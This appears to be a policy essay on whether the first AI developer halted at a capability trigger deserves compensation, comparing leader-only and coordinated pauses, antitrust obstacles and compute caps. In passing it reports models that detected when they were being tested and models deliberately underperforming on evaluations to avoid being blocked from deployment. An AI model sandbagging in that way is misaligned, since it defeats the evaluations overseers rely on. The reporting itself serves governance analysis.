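# Fairness and Compensation for the First AI Developer Halted at a Capability Trigger

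## How a capability trigger stops one developer first

A capability trigger is a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which the developer of an AI model has to stop. If tests show that the model has a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, the developer may not train further until it has shown that it can keep the model safe. Companies and researchers proposed several rules of this kind in 2026, mostly under the name "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get developed in a given jurisdiction. One company will reach the trigger before its competitors, and under the simplest version of the rule it stops while they keep going. That company bears a cost for the sake of public safety, and people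 can reasonably disagree about whether anyone owes it something in return.

### The parts of a halt

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They create a model through a training run, which uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months to gradually adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it does well at its tasks. They first pretrain the model on a vast amount of text, then train it further on particular skills. The developer or an outside tester then runs a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do when instructed. An evaluation for hacking, for example, might test whether the model can break into a protected network. These evaluations don't measure whether the model would do the same thing unprompted, which is harder to test.

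OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 illustrates most of the steps of a halt, although OpenAI was following its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, rather than an outside rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the policy's definition of a "critical" cyber capability: the model can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the critical level, though it had not concluded that Astra had reached it. Anyone who drafts a trigger has to decide whether failing to rule out a capability counts as crossing the threshold, and a rule that counts it will stop companies sooner.

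The stop that follows a test result can cover certain uses of one model, a single training run, or all of a company's frontier training, and the company loses more when the stop is broader. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security requirements and also delayed its biggest training run for a few weeks.

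A halted developer must meet a restart condition, a demonstration of safety, before it may train again. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a popular version in which the company must make a "safety case", a convincing argument that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. The halt has no fixed end date, and Westover doubts that anyone currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. On that view, the halted company either waits a very long time or restarts because the auditors gave way to commercial pressure. Westover expects the second outcome more often, and also worries that regulators with no settled standard might treat companies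 differently for reasons unrelated to safety.

In the last step, the developer resumes work. OpenAI did so and released Astra. According to Rodriguez, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and the outside testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether it was safe. If a rule had given those testers the final decision, the halt might well have continued. OpenAI has since made its internal procedure stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to the public. But the people who decide are still inside OpenAI or on a committee of its foundation's board.

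### Stopping one developer or stopping all of them

A leader-only halt binds only the developer whose model crossed the capability trigger, while an industry-wide halt binds every frontier developer once any one of them crosses it.

Suppose developer A has a three-month lead over developer B, meaning that B would need three months to match A's current best model. A crosses the trigger on January 1. Under a leader-only halt, B keeps training and reaches the same level around April 1, when the same trigger stops it too. What A loses depends on how long each company then takes to meet the restart condition. If both take four months, A resumes on May 1 and B on August 1. A keeps its three-month lead, except during April, when the two have equally good models and A's customers have no particular reason to stay. But B, unlike A, can watch what kind of safety case satisfied the auditors, hire people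 who worked on it, and begin its own before reaching the trigger. If B needs only one month, both companies resume on May 1 and the lead is gone, and if B needs only two weeks, it moves ahead of A. In general, A's new lead equals its old lead, plus the length of B's halt, minus the length of A's.

This arithmetic assumes that the trigger applies to B. A developer outside the jurisdiction that sets the rule never has to stop, and it can catch up with a halted leader as fast as it is able. For the United States, that mainly means Chinese companies. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, summarizing Anthropic's chief executive, reports that American laboratories are sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, but usually only a few months apart from each other. Westover adds that the American lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress comes from drafting,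 which means learning from and copying the leader's work, and a leader that has stopped gives its followers less to copy.

Under an industry-wide halt, A's crossing on January 1 stops B on the same day, and A keeps its three-month lead if everyone also resumes together. B can object that it has been halted over a danger its own models do not yet pose. Researchers have developed a version of this approach called coordinated pausing. In a June report covered by TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would likely be a good thing, but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. A joint halt is legally awkward, however, because antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,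 thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

### From a promise to a proposed law

Capability triggers began as promises that companies made about their own models. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their capabilities were. Anthropic committed to pause if its models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. If it reached a level first, it could therefore have to stop while other developers continued. Anthropic at first accepted this openly, writing that dangerous models elsewhere would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

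The promises were then loosened, each time because of competition. A later version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI introduced a comparable clause in 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new document a plan of action rather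 than a set of commitments, and wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

A company that promises to stop alone is promising to give up its position to competitors that don't, and that promise gets harder to keep as the position becomes more valuable. I think this is a fairer reading of the history than simple bad faith.

The natural answer is to make the stop compulsory for everyone who reaches the trigger. Amodei moved in that direction over the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for outside evaluators inside each company, for coordination among companies in democratic countries and for talks with authoritarian governments. He was careful to add that pacing did not mean halting model training. On November 30 he published a sequel with an outline for legislation. There, Amodei (2026), in *We Must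 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he sets out five principles for a law, and one of them is a capability trigger. In the wording that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reproduces, together with Diario TI's summary, they come to this:

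1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess a new frontier model each time they begin to train it or to use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
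3. Embedded evaluators. Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. The model is banking, where supervisors sit inside the bank.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
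5. Pacing the frontier. Once a model's capabilities passed a set threshold, its developer could not go on training it or put it into use unless there had been "corresponding improvements in safety and security". A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei suggests CAISSI, a body with which Anthropic already works on testing, and proposes no values.

The law would apply only to frontier companies, and Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals. He would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

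### Why the first to arrive pays first

The pacing principle applies to a model that reaches a threshold. As Lifland quotes it, it does not restrict a company whose models are still below the threshold, so in this report's terms it is a leader-only halt. The power to block under the testing principle also applies model by model. Other designs would spread the burden more evenly. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts pacing designs into input limits, which restrict resources such as computing power; safety gates, which a developer has to clear before going further; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress in a given period. A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research would bind all the large developers from the day it took effect, whoever was ahead. The AI Futures Project prefers such caps, while Amodei considered them and preferred the gate. There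 are good safety reasons for his choice, since a gate stops only the models that testers have reason to fear, but it also places the burden on one company at a time, starting with the one whose models are most capable.

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported in August that Amodei had said openly that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or a certain spending on training. Those tests would probably still cover several companies at once, whereas a capability threshold applies at first only to the company that reaches it first.

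Two features of the proposal soften this. A leader whose safety work has kept up with its capabilities passes the threshold without stopping, so only a company whose safeguards have fallen behind is halted. The thresholds also have no values yet, so an agency could set them far enough out that several developers reach them within weeks of each other. Neither feature removes the problem. The first developer to reach a new level must also be the first to work out what "corresponding" safety means there, and American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a short halt matters. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run as "very substantial" in such a race.

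In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues give five criteria for any intervention, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. They too want thresholds, in their case for the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously risky. Past the threshold, they prefer a milder response than a halt, in which the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety and into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

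### Has anyone yet had to stop?

The training pauses of 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI chose to suspend training and hold back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic chose a six-week delay, and Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company can check the dates. The US government's order of June 2 contained something like a trigger, a level of cyber capability that officials measure with a classified benchmark. But R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains that when a model crosses that level, the government only requests access for up to 30 days before a wider release, under a framework described in the order as voluntary.

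Ten days later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic, under export control law, to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order was not a capability trigger in the sense used here, because it restricted access to finished models rather than training, and the stated concern was a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards rather than a threshold set in advance. But it did apply to only one company. In a statement quoted in Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), Anthropic objected that the capability at issue was widely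 available from other models, including one of OpenAI's, which stayed on the market. So far, no law appears to have halted a frontier training run because a model crossed a capability level.

### What is at stake for the halted leader

A company that a trigger stops first (the halted leader) can lose four things. Its lead may shrink or disappear, as in the example of A and B. It loses revenue from the model it cannot finish and from customers who move to a rival with a newer one. It may lose staff, since researchers tend to want to work where the best models are; Rodriguez writes that a company gives up customers, investors and the best researchers for every week it holds back. And it has already spent money on the interrupted run, including on chips and data centers that keep costing money while they sit idle or do less valuable work.

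There are three broad positions on what should follow. The first is that halting only the leader is unjust, because one company bears the cost of safety that benefits everyone while its rivals profit from its absence. The second is that the halted company is owed nothing, because no one has a right to carry on a dangerous activity and the company knew the risk when it chose to race. The third is that the halt may be justified but its cost should be shared, through a portion of rivals' revenue, a guaranteed place at the restart, a jointly owned project or a compensation fund.

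## The case that stopping only the leader is unjust

People who object to one developer stopping alone usually cite safety or competition, and rarely justice, but their reasons also amount to a complaint about fairness. They argue that followers create almost the same danger as the leader and profit from its absence, that the rule penalizes careful testing, and that the leader's sacrifice may benefit the public very little. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and their strength depends mostly on whether the same trigger will later stop the followers too.

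### Followers a few months behind

In the earlier example, developer A has to stop on January 1, and developer B needs three months to match A's model. B uses similar chips, data and methods and is aiming at the same abilities. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett expect similar models to develop similar capabilities, so they would not let B carry on after A has found something dangerous.

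The gap between the two companies can be small by the usual measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. If that trend held for both companies, B's best model on January 1 could complete tasks about 60 percent as long as A's. A company one month behind could complete tasks about 84 percent as long.

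Task length doesn't measure danger, though, and some dangers arrive abruptly. A model that can complete most of the steps needed to break into a well-defended network still can't break in, so on January 1 B's existing model may be harmless while A's is not. But a halt restricts what a company may train next, so it makes more sense to compare the models A and B would each build over the following six months, and those differ only slightly.

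The argument is weakest in claiming that B bears none of the burden. If the trigger binds B, B stops on April 1 and has to make its own safety case. A can complain only that B's burden comes later and may be lighter, because B can learn from A's safety case. That grievance is real but modest. It becomes serious when the rule doesn't cover a follower, such as a company in another country.

### What followers gain while the leader waits

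Much of what a halted leader loses, including customers and researchers, goes to its rivals. In her episode of the podcast from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez expects the rivals' gain to grow as AI takes over more AI research. OpenAI says its AI agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a rival's AI could do all the research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, a one-month pause could leave the halted company behind by several months of progress at today's rate.

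That reasoning applies to a rival that can keep going indefinitely, but a capability trigger also stops the rival when it reaches the threshold. Suppose B works at twice its normal speed while A waits. B then reaches the threshold and stops in mid-February instead of on April 1. If each company needs four months to satisfy the auditors, A restarts on May 1 and B in mid-June. A's lead has shrunk from three months to six weeks, which harms A but still leaves it ahead. Drafting adds something to B's gain, but it adds less as the halt goes on.

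When A stops, B shares in the added safety at A's expense and also gains some of A's business. That is a reason to ask B for a contribution, or at least to keep it from profiting, even though B has done nothing wrong. In ordinary business B would owe A nothing. When a health inspector closes a restaurant, the one across the street keeps the revenue from its extra customers. But that second restaurant has passed the same inspection, while B is still heading toward the level at which A failed the test and has not yet been tested there. The inspector also closes a dirty kitchen to protect the people who eat there, whereas A stops to protect everyone, including B and its customers.

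### The penalty on careful testing

A trigger works only if someone finds the capability. An ability such as hacking may show up only when testers give the model good tools, enough time and several attempts, so skilled testers can find abilities that careless ones miss. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore get different results, and only the one with the better testers would have to stop. That company might not even be the leader, since a less thorough rival could be ahead without knowing it.

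Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests, because testing takes time and companies want to release quickly. They write that others may, intentionally or not, run tests in a way that keeps their models under the threshold. As Rodriguez points out, each company at present sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. A trigger that relied on those evaluations would put cautious developers at a disadvantage, which the criteria of Fist and colleagues rule out, and would give every company a reason to test less thoroughly.

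Caution slows a company's work on capabilities even when no rule requires it. Anthropic said it postponed its next pretraining run because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment, not because an incident forced it to. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 further employees to follow. A rival with a lower standard keeps its equivalent staff working on its next model.

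Better rules can remove most of the unfairness this argument describes. If one outside auditor runs the same tests on every company's models, a diligent company is no longer at much of a disadvantage. Amodei's proposed law would move in that direction with licensed testers and embedded evaluators. Some disadvantage would remain, because models can hide their abilities from tests. 80,000 Hours recounts that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly after working out that a high score would prevent their deployment. A company that checks its own models for this will still find dangerous abilities sooner than one that doesn't.

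### What a lone halt buys the public

Anthropic made a version of the fourth argument about itself in June 2026. It wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause, though it did not promise to, if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and there were systems to verify that they had. It argued that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. One laboratory could pause immediately, but that would mainly change which company was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic also conceded that verification would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

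In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, takes the same view of lone pauses. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that made a similar point, citing "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

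In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. A player does worst by cooperating when the other does not. An AI company is in that position when it slows down while its rivals race, and a leader-only halt puts one company there by law.

How little the public gains from stopping the leader depends on whether the rule also binds the followers. Suppose A pauses voluntarily for four months and no rule binds B. B trains past the threshold on April 1, so A's pause has kept everyone below it for three months, and a longer pause would add nothing. A lone voluntary pause delays the danger by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. Now suppose the trigger also binds B. B stops on April 1, A resumes on May 1 after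 satisfying the auditors, and nobody trains past the threshold without a safety case. The public gets all the protection the rule can give, even though the two companies stopped at different times.

The argument is therefore strong against a voluntary pause, which Anthropic and Felstead had in mind, and much weaker against a compulsory trigger that stops each company when it reaches the threshold. Foreign developers are the main exception. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American ones halted, so a purely American rule would work only for a limited time. A halt that achieves little is also harder to defend to the company that bears it, since the usual justification for making one party take a loss is that the public benefits.

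### Coordinated pausing

These arguments most directly support stopping every developer at once. While A waits, B then can't build the same dangerous model or take A's customers with a newer one, and A's thorough testing delays its rivals as much as it delays A. Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step process for such a halt.

1. Testing. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The threshold should be high, because a pause is such an intrusive measure, but a threshold that is too high would miss models that really are dangerous. The proposal leaves the level open.
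2. Individual pausing. A developer whose model fails stops training it, including fine-tuning, and stops work on similar models. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. Coordinated pausing. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, from a public announcement or from a third party such as a shared auditor. They then pause the development and release of their own similar models.
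4. Investigation. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. It also puts controls in place, such as a staged release. An outside body should probably oversee this.
5. Resumption. Work restarts once the models meet a safety threshold, which might sensibly be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Even in a joint halt, the burdens are not quite equal, because the developer whose model failed does most of the investigating while the others wait. Alaga and Schuett also expect the other developers to want to resume before the one with the dangerous model, unless a law or a commitment prevents it. If they did resume first, only the leader would still be halted.

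They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a company stop. The last column below gives Felstead's view of the legal risk under American antitrust law.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restart | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | Little, because there is no agreement |
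| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | High, because a court could treat it as illegal in itself |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | A regulator | Largely gone, because the companies are obeying a law |

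Alaga and Schuett prefer a binding agreement between companies, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement to voluntary pausing, since money and prestige can easily outweigh public pressure and a single company that stays out might be enough to cause severe harm. They doubt that companies would sign a binding agreement, and a company that did could still break it and pay the penalty. They think a shared auditor comes close to the best mix of useful and achievable. In the long run they want a legal requirement, partly because it is the only version in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision to pause.

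They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence for the benefits, because nobody has tried the scheme. One of those benefits bears on fairness. Under a leader-only halt, a follower gains when the leader fails. If any company's failed test stops all of them instead, each company has a reason to want its rivals' models to be safe and to share what it knows about making them safe.

### The antitrust problem

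Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, "per se", meaning without considering the justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that classed the pause as an output restriction would not consider whether it made anyone safer.

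A court might give safety little weight even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better outcomes. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a monitored pause that follows a failed test, because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general, whom federal enforcement policy does not bind.

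European law has a similar prohibition in Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid the problem by making their commitments independently, having an auditor report a failed test, and not exchanging commercially sensitive information. Felstead's analysis suggests that such precautions offer only limited protection. The features that make a pause dependable, such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

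On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing itself down for safety. These are allegations, and public statements of support fall some way short of a contract to pause. But if courts accepted the distinction, a company could lawfully pause without government involvement only by doing so alone, which is the kind of pause that hurts the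 leader most.

Felstead considered a statute the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that complied would clearly not be conspiring with its competitors. He thought this the least likely route in the near term, and the politics have not obviously improved since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A statute would remove the antitrust obstacle to a leader-only halt as well as to an industry-wide one, so legislators willing to pass a trigger could choose between the two on grounds of safety and fairness.

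### Limits that apply to every company

A law that limited how companies use their computing power would also avoid singling anyone out. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, requiring each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to run models for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would amount to a pause, but companies would still earn money from their existing models.

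The group argues that such a limit is fair because it applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. A safety case gives officials more room for favoritism, because a company has no way to prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Someone could still bribe officials to overlook a breach of the computing limit, but the group thinks this would be easier to catch, because a company either kept to the percentage or didn't.

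The group acknowledges that equal treatment sacrifices some safety. A fixed percentage produces most of its delay while models are still relatively weak, but the group would rather have the extra time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and models can help more with safety research. It thinks a well-run system of safety cases would do better, if a government could be trusted to run one. Equal percentages also preserve existing advantages, since a company with five times as many chips as its rival still has five times as many for research after both have set aside the required 95 percent.

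### The objection from smaller companies

That last point is close to the main complaint against stopping everyone. An industry-wide halt binds companies whose models crossed no threshold, and it may keep the leader in first place. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reported this objection in September from several companies outside the leading group. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market in a freeze. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that rivals who could no longer compete on quality would have to sell themselves to the leaders or go out of business. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere,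 said that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution.

These speakers mostly have businesses to protect, but so do the companies asking for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that, days before its June statement, Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Alaga and Schuett had already foreseen that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors. They recommend transparent tests and whistleblower protection, reasoning that such a trick would need several teams to cooperate and that someone would probably talk. Chinese state media have raised a related objection about who sets the terms. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily* describing the proposed agreement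 as a club that drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

Part of the answer is that a legal trigger differs from what Frosst describes, because a regulator would set the threshold and decide when work resumes, and the leading companies would not arrange the terms among themselves. A general halt also doesn't lengthen the leader's lead. B loses the chance to catch up while A is halted, but that chance existed only because of the halt, and B had no prior claim to it.

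B does lose other things it could fairly expect to keep. Without a halt it might have overtaken A through better research, and during a long freeze it could run out of money because it has only the weaker product to sell. Bedoya's warning is about companies in that position, and they aren't helped by the fact that the leader's lead hasn't grown.

A better reply is to stop only those developers close enough to reach the trigger before the leader is likely to resume. If A's halt lasts four months, a company that is six months behind at its present pace cannot reach the threshold before A restarts, so stopping it adds nothing to safety. Bellamy's institute, by his own estimate, would be free to continue. Alaga and Schuett already propose a limit of this kind. Their scheme covers only frontier models similar to the one that failed, although they leave others to decide how to measure similarity.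 Since nobody knows in advance how long a halt will last, the regulator would have to review the list of halted companies as more of them came close to the trigger.

B would still be on that list, and it could point out that the trigger would have stopped it on April 1 anyway. Stopping B in January does add a margin of safety, because tests are imprecise and a training run can carry a model well past a threshold before anyone tests it again. But the earlier stop mostly protects A's position. That is defensible if the halt is short and both companies can see the evidence for it, since neither then gains on the other because of a safety rule. It gets harder to defend with each month B waits for A to solve a problem in A's own model.

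## The case that the halted leader is owed nothing

If a trigger stops every developer at the same level of capability, the leader's only special burden is that it gets there first. That is the main reason for thinking nobody owes it anything. Other reasons are that the leader built the dangerous model, knew the rule, never owned its lead, and can keep selling its existing models.

### The same line for everyone

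The main argument appeared in 2023 in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI risk write. *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (Colbourn, 2023) had called for a worldwide stop to frontier AI development until there was a consensus that it was safe to resume. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who writes there in a personal capacity, replied. He put his own p(doom) at about 80 percent, but he considered a global stop unworkable and preferred responsible scaling policies enforced by governments.

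Another commenter, Akash, asked what would happen under such a policy when a company's model turned out to have a dangerous capability. Hubinger replied that presumably only that company would have to pause. Akash accepted this for an ability such as hacking, but was less sure about a model that could copy itself, deceive people or build better AI systems. Akash asked whether stopping the first company would be enough if three to ten others were within a few months of the same result.

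Hubinger thought the leading company would have to stop at a capability trigger and try to show, for example, that it understood its model well enough to continue. If it couldn't, the other companies would catch up and the rule would block them all at the same trigger, which shouldn't be dangerous as long as the triggers were in the right places. If it could, it would stay ahead of the others until the next trigger, where it would have to meet a higher standard.

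Hubinger was defending the rule as a safety measure and did not discuss compensation, but his argument also answers part of the leader's complaint. While the leader is halted, a follower can't build the model that the leader may not build, and it faces the same demand when it reaches the trigger. A company that objects to this is objecting to being first, even though it was trying to be first.

### An eight-week lead and a twelve-week halt

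Suppose developer A is eight weeks ahead of developer B when A reaches the trigger, and A needs twelve weeks to satisfy the auditors. B reaches A's level at the end of week 8. If no rule stops B, it is four weeks ahead when A restarts at the end of week 12. If the same trigger halts B and B is still waiting when A restarts, the two companies are level.

What happens next depends on how long B has to wait. This table assumes that both companies work at the same speed whenever they are allowed to train.

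| Length of B's halt | B resumes after | Position once both are training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never stops | B leads by 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | Week 10 | B leads by 2 weeks |
| 4 weeks | Week 12 | Level |
| 8 weeks | Week 16 | A leads by 4 weeks |
| 12 weeks | Week 20 | A leads by 8 weeks |

Hubinger's happier outcome, in which the leader moves on and stays ahead, therefore requires either that A satisfy the auditors within eight weeks, before B arrives, or that B take more than four weeks to satisfy them. If B finds the safety problem much easier, A falls behind even though the rule treated both companies identically.

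Under the same-line argument, every competitor must meet the same standard as the leader to get past the trigger, but the leader may still lose its position. Whether that equal treatment is enough depends on what the leader was entitled to.

### A danger the developer made

A halted leader protects everyone, including its rivals and their customers, from its own model, so the rivals don't owe it a contribution for that protection. Similarly, if a factory has to stop releasing poison into a river, the towns downstream benefit but owe the factory nothing, because they were already entitled to clean water.

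The case is more complicated if a second factory upstream is about to release the same poison. The first factory can reasonably demand that the inspectors visit the second one too. But this is a complaint about equal treatment, and the remedy is to inspect both factories. If the trigger also binds B, then B is inspected too, eight weeks later.

This argument is in some tension with Hubinger's, which requires the trigger to be set where models are not yet dangerous, so that the whole industry can safely catch up and wait there. If the trigger has that margin of safety, A hasn't created a serious hazard when it stops. The rule has kept it from creating one by going further. I think the argument survives in this weaker form, since people aren't usually owed payment for being prevented from endangering others. But it is then wrong to treat A as a wrongdoer paying for damage it has caused.

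Amodei's proposed law would halt only a company whose safety work had fallen behind, so a halt would partly reflect how A had divided its staff and computing power. Blaming A seems fair if a different division would have prevented the halt. If Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, even the most diligent leader would have to stop. It would still have no right to continue, but it would not have brought the halt on itself by neglecting safety, so the case for sharing its loss would be a little stronger.

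### Notice, ownership and existing sales

A developer that knows about a trigger can prepare for it. It can begin its safety case early, keep enough cash to cover an idle period and warn its investors, who can then decide whether the likely return justifies the risk. Advance notice may also provide a legal defense to a claim for payment. Morally, someone who accepts a known risk for a large reward has a weaker claim to sympathy when it materializes.

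The argument from notice holds only if the notice was specific enough to act on. The thresholds in Amodei's outline have no values yet, and a company may have bought chips for its next training run years before anyone sets them. Notice also can't make a bad rule fair. A law that stopped only companies whose names began with A would be unjust even if Congress announced it ten years in advance.

A company owns its chips and its model weights, but its lead is only a comparison between its position and another company's. B could erase A's lead by finding a better training method, and A would have no grounds for complaint. On this view, the public owes A nothing for losing a lead that A had no right to keep.

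The point that nobody owns a lead is a good reply to a company that claims a right to stay in first place. But although A has no right to win against B, it does have an interest in competing on equal terms, and losing to a better method is different from losing because the government held it back. The case against compensation therefore depends on the same-line argument, that the rule applies to both companies. If it really does, A has lost its lead in a fair contest that included a safety test. Otherwise, A can complain that the terms were unequal, and the fact that nobody owns a lead doesn't answer that complaint.

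Finally, the company can still earn money during a halt, because Amodei's version of the trigger wouldn't take its earlier models off the market. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, published in Semafor, that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch anyway. A company with a profitable business in existing models might get through a twelve-week halt without much trouble.

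The strength of this point depends on how much the halt covers. Alaga and Schuett would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, which would cut into current income. Even if a halted company can keep selling, its product can gradually fall behind. In the example, B has nothing better to offer than A's current model until week 8. After that, a shared trigger would stop B from offering anything beyond the line, but without one, A's customers could leave for a stronger model from week 9.

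### A lead as time to spend on safety

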